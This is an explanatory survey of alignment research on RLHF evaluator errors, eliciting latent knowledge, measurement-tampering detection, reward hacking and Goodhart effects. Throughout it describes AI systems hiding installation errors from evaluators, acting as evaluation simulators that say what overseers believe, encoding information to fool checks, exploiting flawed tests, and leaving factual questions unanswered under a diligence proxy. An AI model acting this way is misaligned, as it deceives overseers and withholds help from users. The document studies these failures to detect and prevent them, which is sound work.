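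### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate what an assistant has achieved. In the example, the evaluator overestimates the return by 1.4. For a policy *π*, write *J*(*π*) for its average true return, *J*_obs(*π*) for its average apparent return, and *E*⁺(*π*) and *E*⁻(*π*) for the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

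$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more than the reference policy and it also appears better. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less but it is actually worse. For example, a PhD student would be overjustifying if they spent their whole weekly hour with their advisor proving how hard they had worked. The advisor would be well informed, but the two would have no time left to discuss what to do next.

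Their main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If RLHF selects a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not appear best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The selected policy has a higher *J*_obs than the best policy but a lower *J*, so by the equation its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

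In one of their examples, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card, worth 1, and can then try to install a software package called CUDA. Success is worth 10 and a visible failure −5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure is worth −6 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. The log then looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. The results depend on how likely the installation is to succeed and how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA:

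| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True return (apparent return) with 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | True return (apparent return) with 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 (−2) | 1 (−4.4) |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 (3.5) | −2.5 (−2.5) |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 (4.5) | −3.4 (−2.9) |

The assistant learns to hide errors it should log when the evaluator is less suspicious. With a more suspicious evaluator, the assistant should stop, but it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator prefers a visible failure to silence, which it takes for a cover-up. Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

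In another of their examples, the assistant learns the wrong behavior however likely the evaluator thinks it is that silence means success. The assistant may install the NumPy package. The installation reports only errors by default, so it leaves no message if it succeeds. The evaluator wants this quiet installation, but an assistant that doesn't try to install NumPy leaves the same log. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and a long report carries a penalty of 1. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation. Below 30%, it learns to produce the long report, which the evaluator doesn't want.

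### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could interpret the feedback in light of them. Suppose a simulated robot hand stops in front of a ball, and the evaluator approves because the hand seems, from the camera's angle, to have grasped it. The designer should then treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator likes grasping the ball, not stopping in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025) report in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that evaluators made this mistake in a 2017 RLHF experiment. They add that later work found similar models misleading people who lacked the time or expertise to check answers and programs.

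Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions lead to the same feedback if they differ by a constant plus some function *G′* that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes:

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\quad\text{for every } o$$

No amount of feedback can distinguish such functions. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values both at 10. Their feedback would be the same if they valued success with suppression at 100 and success without it at −80, because the average is still 10. An assistant that learned the second set of values would suppress errors, even though the program had modelled the evaluator correctly.

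The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Only one log has more than one possible explanation, and the evaluator's judgments of the other logs determine the value of stopping after the first installation. The value of a quiet success then follows from the evaluator's judgment of the ambiguous log. Lang and colleagues also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

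Lang and colleagues tested both versions of RLHF with simulated evaluators in four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy every time, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three settings. In the fourth, its policy still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They consider one of the three successes lucky, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. The simulated evaluators followed the assumed formula exactly, and the program was given their beliefs, so these tests check the mathematics but don't show that the method would work with real people.

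Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré suppose that people think about features, such as whether a program is correct or tidy, and add up the value of the features they believe are present. In their model, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. If an evaluator believes that every tidy program is correct and every untidy one is not, their feedback reveals only the combined value of tidiness and correctness. Feedback on a program they know to be tidy but wrong would separate the two values.

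Designers don't have a list of the features people use either. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features works if the evaluator's features can be computed from it by adding and subtracting in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations to build a larger set that meets this condition, but they have not tested the idea.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

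Even if evaluators never make a mistake during training, perhaps because the designers give them only cases they can judge, the AI system may later face harder cases where it knows things the evaluators don't. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report what it believes about things its trainers cannot see.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the room will show. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place, the predictor may correctly forecast that image while representing the theft internally. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

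The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents and answer "no", or it could learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe and answer "yes". Christiano and his colleagues called the first the direct translator and the second the human simulator. Both give the same answers whenever the video shows what really happened. According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's, so ELK is closely related to the pointers problem.

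### What counts as an honest answer

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically by representing the world as a network of variables that cause one another. A variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, the relevant variables are those that are latent for the people asking the questions.

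Two people or systems can also differ in what they can infer from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator sees the numbers but can't interpret them, while the drone uses them to work out the shapes of nearby objects. The shapes are latent for both, but the drone can make much better guesses about them.

An answer about a variable *Y* is truthful if it gives the real value of *Y*. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable after making its observations *o*:

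$$\text{honest answer}=\arg\max_y\;\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)$$

The subscript *A* means that the probabilities come from the agent's own world model. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who ignores an accurate linesman because they wrongly believe he took a bribe. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the truth, because its best guess is then always right.

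Rewarding an agent only for true answers seems to offer a way to train it for honesty without knowing what it believes, but the evaluator has to know which answers are true. If the agent gets a reward for every true answer and nothing for a false one, it maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. When the reward depends on the evaluator's judgement, an evaluator who misjudges an answer either rewards a false one or withholds the reward from a true one.

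### The evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues define an evaluation simulator as an agent that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe. Their example is an agent that learns to label computer programs as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. A human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person, but an evaluator could also be a test or another AI system.

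Friedl and colleagues first prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a program has a subtle bug, and knows that the engineer overlooks this bug 95% of the time and never rejects a correct program. The engineer will call the program correct with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. The agent earns far more reward by answering "correct", although it believes the program has the bug.

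Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer instead mislabelled 20% of all programs at random, they would call this one incorrect with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The honest answer, "incorrect", would still earn more reward.

Now suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly, but would miss some of the bugs in harder programs later. Friedl and colleagues show that this is a case of goal misgeneralization, which they define for a training objective *U* and a set of training situations. An agent misgeneralizes if it

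- acts optimally by *U* in all the training situations, and
- in new situations, acts optimally by some other objective *Ũ* while doing very badly by *U*.

The first condition rules out agents that never learned the task. The second distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is confused. An agent can misgeneralize whenever *U* and *Ũ* lead to the same best behavior throughout training. For the labelling agent, *U* rewards saying what is true and *Ũ* rewards saying what the engineer would believe. The two answers always match on programs the engineer can judge.

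Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere, and that the training method does not favor any agent over another that is equally capable in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. They say in their abstract that no method that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

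### What the impossibility result assumes

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. If a method is indifferent between a good agent and a bad one that both earn full reward in training, then by definition it might produce the bad one. The theorem adds that the evaluation simulator is always one of the candidates, however carefully the designers choose cases that the evaluator can judge. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce the simulator, and a method that produced honest agents 99% of the time could still satisfy the theorem.

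Real training methods may favor honesty over the evaluation simulator, or the reverse. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. The tendency to learn simpler functions first favors honesty if "say what is true" is simpler for a network than "say what the engineer would believe", but it could favor the evaluation simulator if people's beliefs are easier to predict than the truth.

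Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the designers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets aside the problem of mismatched ontologies, which would make ELK harder. If a system's model of an illness has no variable for depression, it is unclear what an honest answer to "Is this patient depressed?" would be.

The theorem leaves designers two main options. They can inspect what happens inside a system, because two agents that behave identically in training may compute their answers differently. They can also try to bias training towards the honest agent.

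### Proposals that use the predictor's internal state

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ELK proposals. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 main prizes, and gave out $274,000 in total. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main strategies, many of which use the predictor's internal state, and gives a counterexample to each.

One strategy is to reward the reporter when its answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. If the camera shows the same picture with and without the diamond, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among stories that fit the picture, so its answers would vary without being any more accurate.

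Training could instead reward the reporter when its answers help another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could encode information for this system in its choice of words. Restricting the reporter to "yes" and "no" does not fully solve this, because it could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

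Another proposal considers a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it move. The direct translator's answers barely change between that attempt and the one before, but the human simulator's flip from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Designers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes what it describes.

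These counterexamples describe possible systems that nobody has observed. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal after finding one plausible failure, even though the proposal might still work on the systems people build. It is unsure whether some of the failures are computationally feasible. For example, one strategy compresses the predictor's state so that the reporter has too little information to work out what people will believe. The obvious way for a dishonest system to get around this would involve listing every possible world.

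### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Harris and colleagues try to bias training without looking inside the model. During training, each prompt describes how good the evaluator is. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that the model never encountered in training. Harris and colleagues hope the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and will extend this to one who can't be fooled.

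In one experiment, a small language model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* measured how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated the level. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator whom flattery did not sway at all, and the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time. The rate was 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions.

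Of the nine training runs in the average, six produced models that responded strongly to the description, while the other three produced models that still agreed with wrong answers, much as the original model had. Training also included some evaluators with *s* below 1, who rewarded honesty more than agreement. These gave the model examples of honest behavior to generalize from, which it would not have had if every evaluator in training could be fooled in the same way.

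In the other experiment, a model learned to write about politics from slanted articles, each labelled as progressive or conservative. When the researchers then asked for unbiased writing, an AI grader rated 64.8% of the model's paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels and 82% before any of this training. The labels therefore offset part of the slanted articles' effect. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, so its ratings may have been biased toward that model's style. They present both experiments as small proofs of concept.

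### Detecting tampered measurements

Designers who can't ensure honest reports may still be able to detect when a good result is fake. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements are always right. In a larger, untrusted set, the measurements sometimes all indicate a success that did not happen. A detector learns from both sets without being told which successes are fake, and then has to distinguish the fake successes from the real ones.

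One dataset turns the diamond story into short computer programs. A list called a vault contains a diamond object, and lines of code by a protector and a robber then change the list. Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in their description. In a fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may trick its auditors, texts edited according to complicated rules, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

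Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, reasoning that a model that predicts tampered measurements well must represent the tampering somewhere. They then looked for that representation with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One method trains a probe to recognize examples where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. It then applies the probe to cases where every measurement indicates success.

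This method did better than simple baselines on the diamond programs, the stories and the edited texts, but on the stories and texts it fell well short of a model trained on the true answers. On the functions, no method came close to that performance, and the simple baselines beat the probes. Roger and colleagues consider the functions the dataset closest to a problem programmers would soon face. But the model was poor at predicting which tests the functions would pass, so it may not have had much knowledge to elicit. The functions also included no failed tampering that left strong evidence behind, so the method had little to learn from.

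Later detectors have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models deliberately trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The detectors were meant to flag cases in which a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity on trusted examples. They worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but not yet when missing a case would be serious.

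*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that detects reward hacking while a model is still writing its answer. Wilhelm and colleagues trained it to distinguish a model trained only on examples of reward hacking from one that had seen none, then tested it on models trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. However, Wilhelm and colleagues used another AI model's judgements of the answers as the correct labels, so the scores measure agreement with an evaluator that sees only the output. The monitor would score lower for correctly classifying an answer that this evaluator got wrong.

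### Reading what a model believes

It may be easier to get a model to reveal a belief than to find the belief in its activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. The most helpful technique in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it. Tools that examine activations also helped, but less.

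This is encouraging for ELK, but these models had learned to deny a particular fact that the researchers knew. An evaluation simulator might not have learned to deny anything. It would answer as the evaluator expects because it interprets the question as asking for that answer, and a different opening might only change which evaluator it simulates.

The main risk in probing a model's activations for a belief is finding a feature that only correlates with it. *MechELK* (2026) adds a check of whether changing the features a probe finds also changes what the model says. This reduced false positives by 34% compared with probing alone. The check can show that a feature affects the model's answers, but not that the feature is the model's own belief, because a representation of what people believe would also affect an evaluation simulator's answers.

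To tell these apart, researchers need to measure what a model thinks is true separately from what it thinks the evaluator will accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with models that learned to write programs for a reward based on flawed tests. The models could pass these tests without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that evaluated as equal to any correct answer. By the end of training in their main experiment, the programs' pass rate had reached 0.86 on the flawed tests and fallen to 0.12 on the complete tests.

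At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. Two other AI models scored the replies. The model became better first at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at describing how to exploit them, all before it exploited the tests often. Its replies to direct questions revealed more than the reasoning it wrote while programming.

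The researchers then compared the model's activations just before high-scoring and low-scoring replies to each question. The average difference gave a direction in activation space for each ability. Removing these directions reduced exploitation and left most of the model's programming skill intact, which suggests the model was using what they represent. But the scores used to find the directions came from the model's own replies, so the method depends on candid answers. It would be much less reliable with a model that had learned to give evaluators the answers they expect.

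Correcting the reward did not remove what the model had learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests partway through training, the model largely stopped exploiting the tests, but it could still describe how to exploit the flawed ones when asked. When they brought back the flawed tests, it quickly began exploiting them again.

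## Why optimizing a proxy drives it away from the target

In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the flawed tests were a proxy, an observable measure used in place of the target. As the model's programs scored better on these tests, they got worse at solving the problems. The economist Charles Goodhart described a related pattern in monetary policy in 1975, and people now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This pattern has several causes, and the simplest is random error in the measure.

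### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a donor chooses between charities by their ratings. Write *G* for how much good a charity does compared with the average, and *X* for the error in its rating, so that the rating is *M* = *G* + *X*. If *G* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected good from a charity rated *m* is

$$E[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

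If *G* and *X* have the same variance, the donor should expect a charity rated 3 to deliver 1.5. If the error's standard deviation is twice the target's, its variance is four times as large, and the donor should expect only 3/5 = 0.6. The ratings are right on average, but a highly rated charity has probably been lucky as well as good, so a donor who looks for high ratings selects for both luck and quality.

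The shortfall grows as the donor searches harder, but the donor still ends up better off. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the best-rated of 100 charities has, on average, a rating of about 3.5 and delivers about 1.8. The best-rated of 10,000 has a rating of about 5.4 and delivers about 2.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if this were the only effect, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected value of the target.

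A donor who knows how large the errors are can correct for them. A charity rated 4 with an error variance of 4 should deliver 0.8 on average, so one rated 3 with an error variance of 1 is the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of correction often requires too much computation.

### Errors with heavy tails

Searching harder can be useless or worse if very large errors are too common. Suppose both standard deviations are still 1, but a clerical mistake adds 10 to the rating of one charity in 1,000. Charities rated at least 3 deliver about 1.7 on average. Those rated at least 8 deliver only about 0.1, because nearly all of them got that rating because of the mistake.

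In this example, a donor who insisted on a rating of 13 would be selecting for real merit again. That never happens if the errors have a heavy enough tail, because however high the donor sets the bar, most of the charities that clear it do so through error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[G\mid G+X\ge t]=E[G]$$

so in the limit the donor does no better than by choosing at random. The theorem has four conditions:

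- *G* and *X* are independent.
- *G* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it.
- *G* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. For some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ Pr(*G* > *t*)/Pr(*X* > *t*) must shrink to zero as *t* grows.

They also prove that the expected value of *G* rises without limit if *X* is light-tailed and independent of *G*, and *G* has no upper limit. Light-tailed here means that Pr(*X* > *t* + 1)/Pr(*X* > *t*) shrinks to zero as *t* grows, as it does for a normal distribution.

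In practice, a proxy's error often depends on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent and find that the kind of Goodhart effect stays the same if both have light tails. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which further optimization makes the target worse.

### Selecting and intervening

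So far the donor has only chosen between existing charities. But if charities learn how the ratings work, they may spend money on whatever raises their rating. The ratings could then lose their connection with the good that charities do, even if they had been very accurate before. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set out what has become the standard classification:

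| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme scores | Trusting a wind gauge beyond the speeds it was built for |
| Causal | An action changes the link between proxy and target | A teacher raising grades by altering them |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure | People breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

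Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone. Causal effects require an intervention in the world, and adversarial effects require a second agent. The delusion box is a causal case, because an agent that programs its own observations breaks their link with the world. A chatbot developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is only selecting, while a coding agent that edits its own tests is intervening. Checking that a proxy is accurate on ordinary behavior therefore does not show whether it will stay accurate when a system can intervene on it.

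### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also fail because it omits part of the target. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a robot whose proxy depends on only some of the attributes that people value. Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure.

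Suppose total utility is the sum of the four attributes, none can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are zero, and by then utility has fallen to about 14.1.

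The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Suppose a system can raise revenue to *x* only by lowering well-being to 1 − 2ˣ. Well-being is then −1 at a revenue of 1 and −1,023 at a revenue of 10. A system that maximizes revenue will still choose the higher revenue because its objective does not include well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives general conditions under which optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low. The proxy must increase continuously with the attributes it includes, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Utility must be continuous and increase with every attribute. The attributes must share limited resources, so that at the limit, raising one means lowering another. The set of feasible states with at least any given utility must also be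 compact, which here roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about shared resources. If improving the proxy also improved the omitted attributes, there would be no need for a trade-off. The theorem also concerns optimization that continues indefinitely, and in the example, the early optimization helped.

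### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however an agent optimizes it. Write *J*₁(*π*) for the expected return of a policy *π* by the true reward and *J*₂(*π*) for its expected return by the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π′* such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

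In other words, switching from *π′* to *π* looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse.

For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the other two, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe if the robot's choices are never random, because cleaning one more rewarded room always makes up for leaving the kitchen uncleaned.

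This guarantee can fail when the robot acts randomly. If the robot always cleans only the attic, it scores 1 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, it scores 0.9 by the proxy and 1.9 by the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens in every environment they consider. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one treats all policies as equal. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the agent can adjust these frequencies by tiny amounts. Unless the rewards meet one of these two conditions, some small adjustment raises one reward's expected return and lowers the other's.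 Restricting the agent to policies that score near the proxy's maximum does not prevent this, because small adjustments are still possible. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy counts as hackable if an agent *could* exploit it, even though training may never find the policies that do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what designers worry about. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

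### Measuring overoptimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how soon optimization becomes harmful in RLHF. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 language models against these proxies. They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

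They measured optimization by KL divergence, which indicates how far the probabilities of a model's responses have moved from their starting point. With *d* as its square root, the gold score *R* followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* does best at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, and all the gains are gone by *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

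Larger proxy models and more data gave higher gold scores. The size of the language model itself made little difference to how much it overoptimized, although the experiment tested only two sizes. The paper attributes the eventual decline in gold scores mostly to extremal effects, since regressional effects with normal errors would only have slowed the improvement. The experiment does not include the errors people make when they see only part of what a system did.

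Later work has filled in how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards. They prove that with *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of *N* such responses gains roughly *σ*√(2 log *N*), and *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so it raises this ceiling by only about 40%. It also means that designers should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the data.

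They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score, although log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a new policy.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and found that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the levelling off to a penalty on KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs.

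The models learned different behaviors from the two proxies, neither of which checked facts. One proxy favored confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests. The other favored a show of diligence, and models trained on it left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

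A proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it will do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of policy, errors in scoring responses the model is initially very unlikely to give have little effect over a limited period of training. Some errors even help. If a model often gives mediocre answers, scoring them too low can keep training from getting stuck on them.

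### Proxy compression

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) tries to unify these findings under the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator reduces many qualities of a response to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Training then optimizes strongly for high scores, and over time the model and the evaluator adapt to each other. Wang, Tian and colleagues expect more capable models to progress from exploiting surface features, such as length, to faking their reasoning, manipulating the evaluator and finally tampering with tests or tools.

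Much of this restates earlier results in new terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown what happens when a proxy discards part of the target, and Gao and colleagues had measured the effect of searching harder. The hypothesis has no formula for how much harm a given amount of compression will cause.

Compression doesn't always lead to hacking either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single score can rank every response correctly. Wang, Du and colleagues' results also suggest that a blind spot in the proxy may not be enough to cause hacking. Their proxies gave about the same score whether or not a model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, and training did not make models go along more often. Training changed behavior where a proxy gave the wrong behavior a higher score.

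The hypothesis goes beyond the earlier theorems by implying that hacking gets worse as models become more capable, and that repeated rounds of adaptation often preserve an evaluator's blind spots. The evidence on capability is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Wang, Du and colleagues cite 2025 work on repeated adaptation in which further rounds of RLHF reduced overoptimization, though by less each time. The proposed progression from surface features to tampering would be a more distinctive prediction if the hypothesis specified when each step should occur.

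### When a proxy works well enough

Companies have trained useful chatbots on imperfect proxies for years, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. This is compatible with the theorems, which mostly concern unlimited optimization or the worst policy an agent could find.

One safeguard is to optimize less. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the one with the highest score. Suppose the proxy score is badly wrong for one action in 10,000. If the agent chooses at random from the top-scoring 1%, its chance of picking one of these misjudged actions is at most 1%, even if all of them are in that group. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action might pick a misjudged action every time. This safeguard works only if the distribution is safe to begin with.

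A KL penalty also keeps a model close to its starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between optimizing the proxy and optimizing the gold reward depends on the strength of this penalty and the proxy's mean squared error. The result assumes that the proxy's errors average out, so it does not cover proxies with a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

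The penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one response in a trillion has a proxy score of a million because of an error. A model that gave such responses once in 100,000 times would raise its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. The highest-scoring responses they found by searching were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They warn that future reward models may be different.

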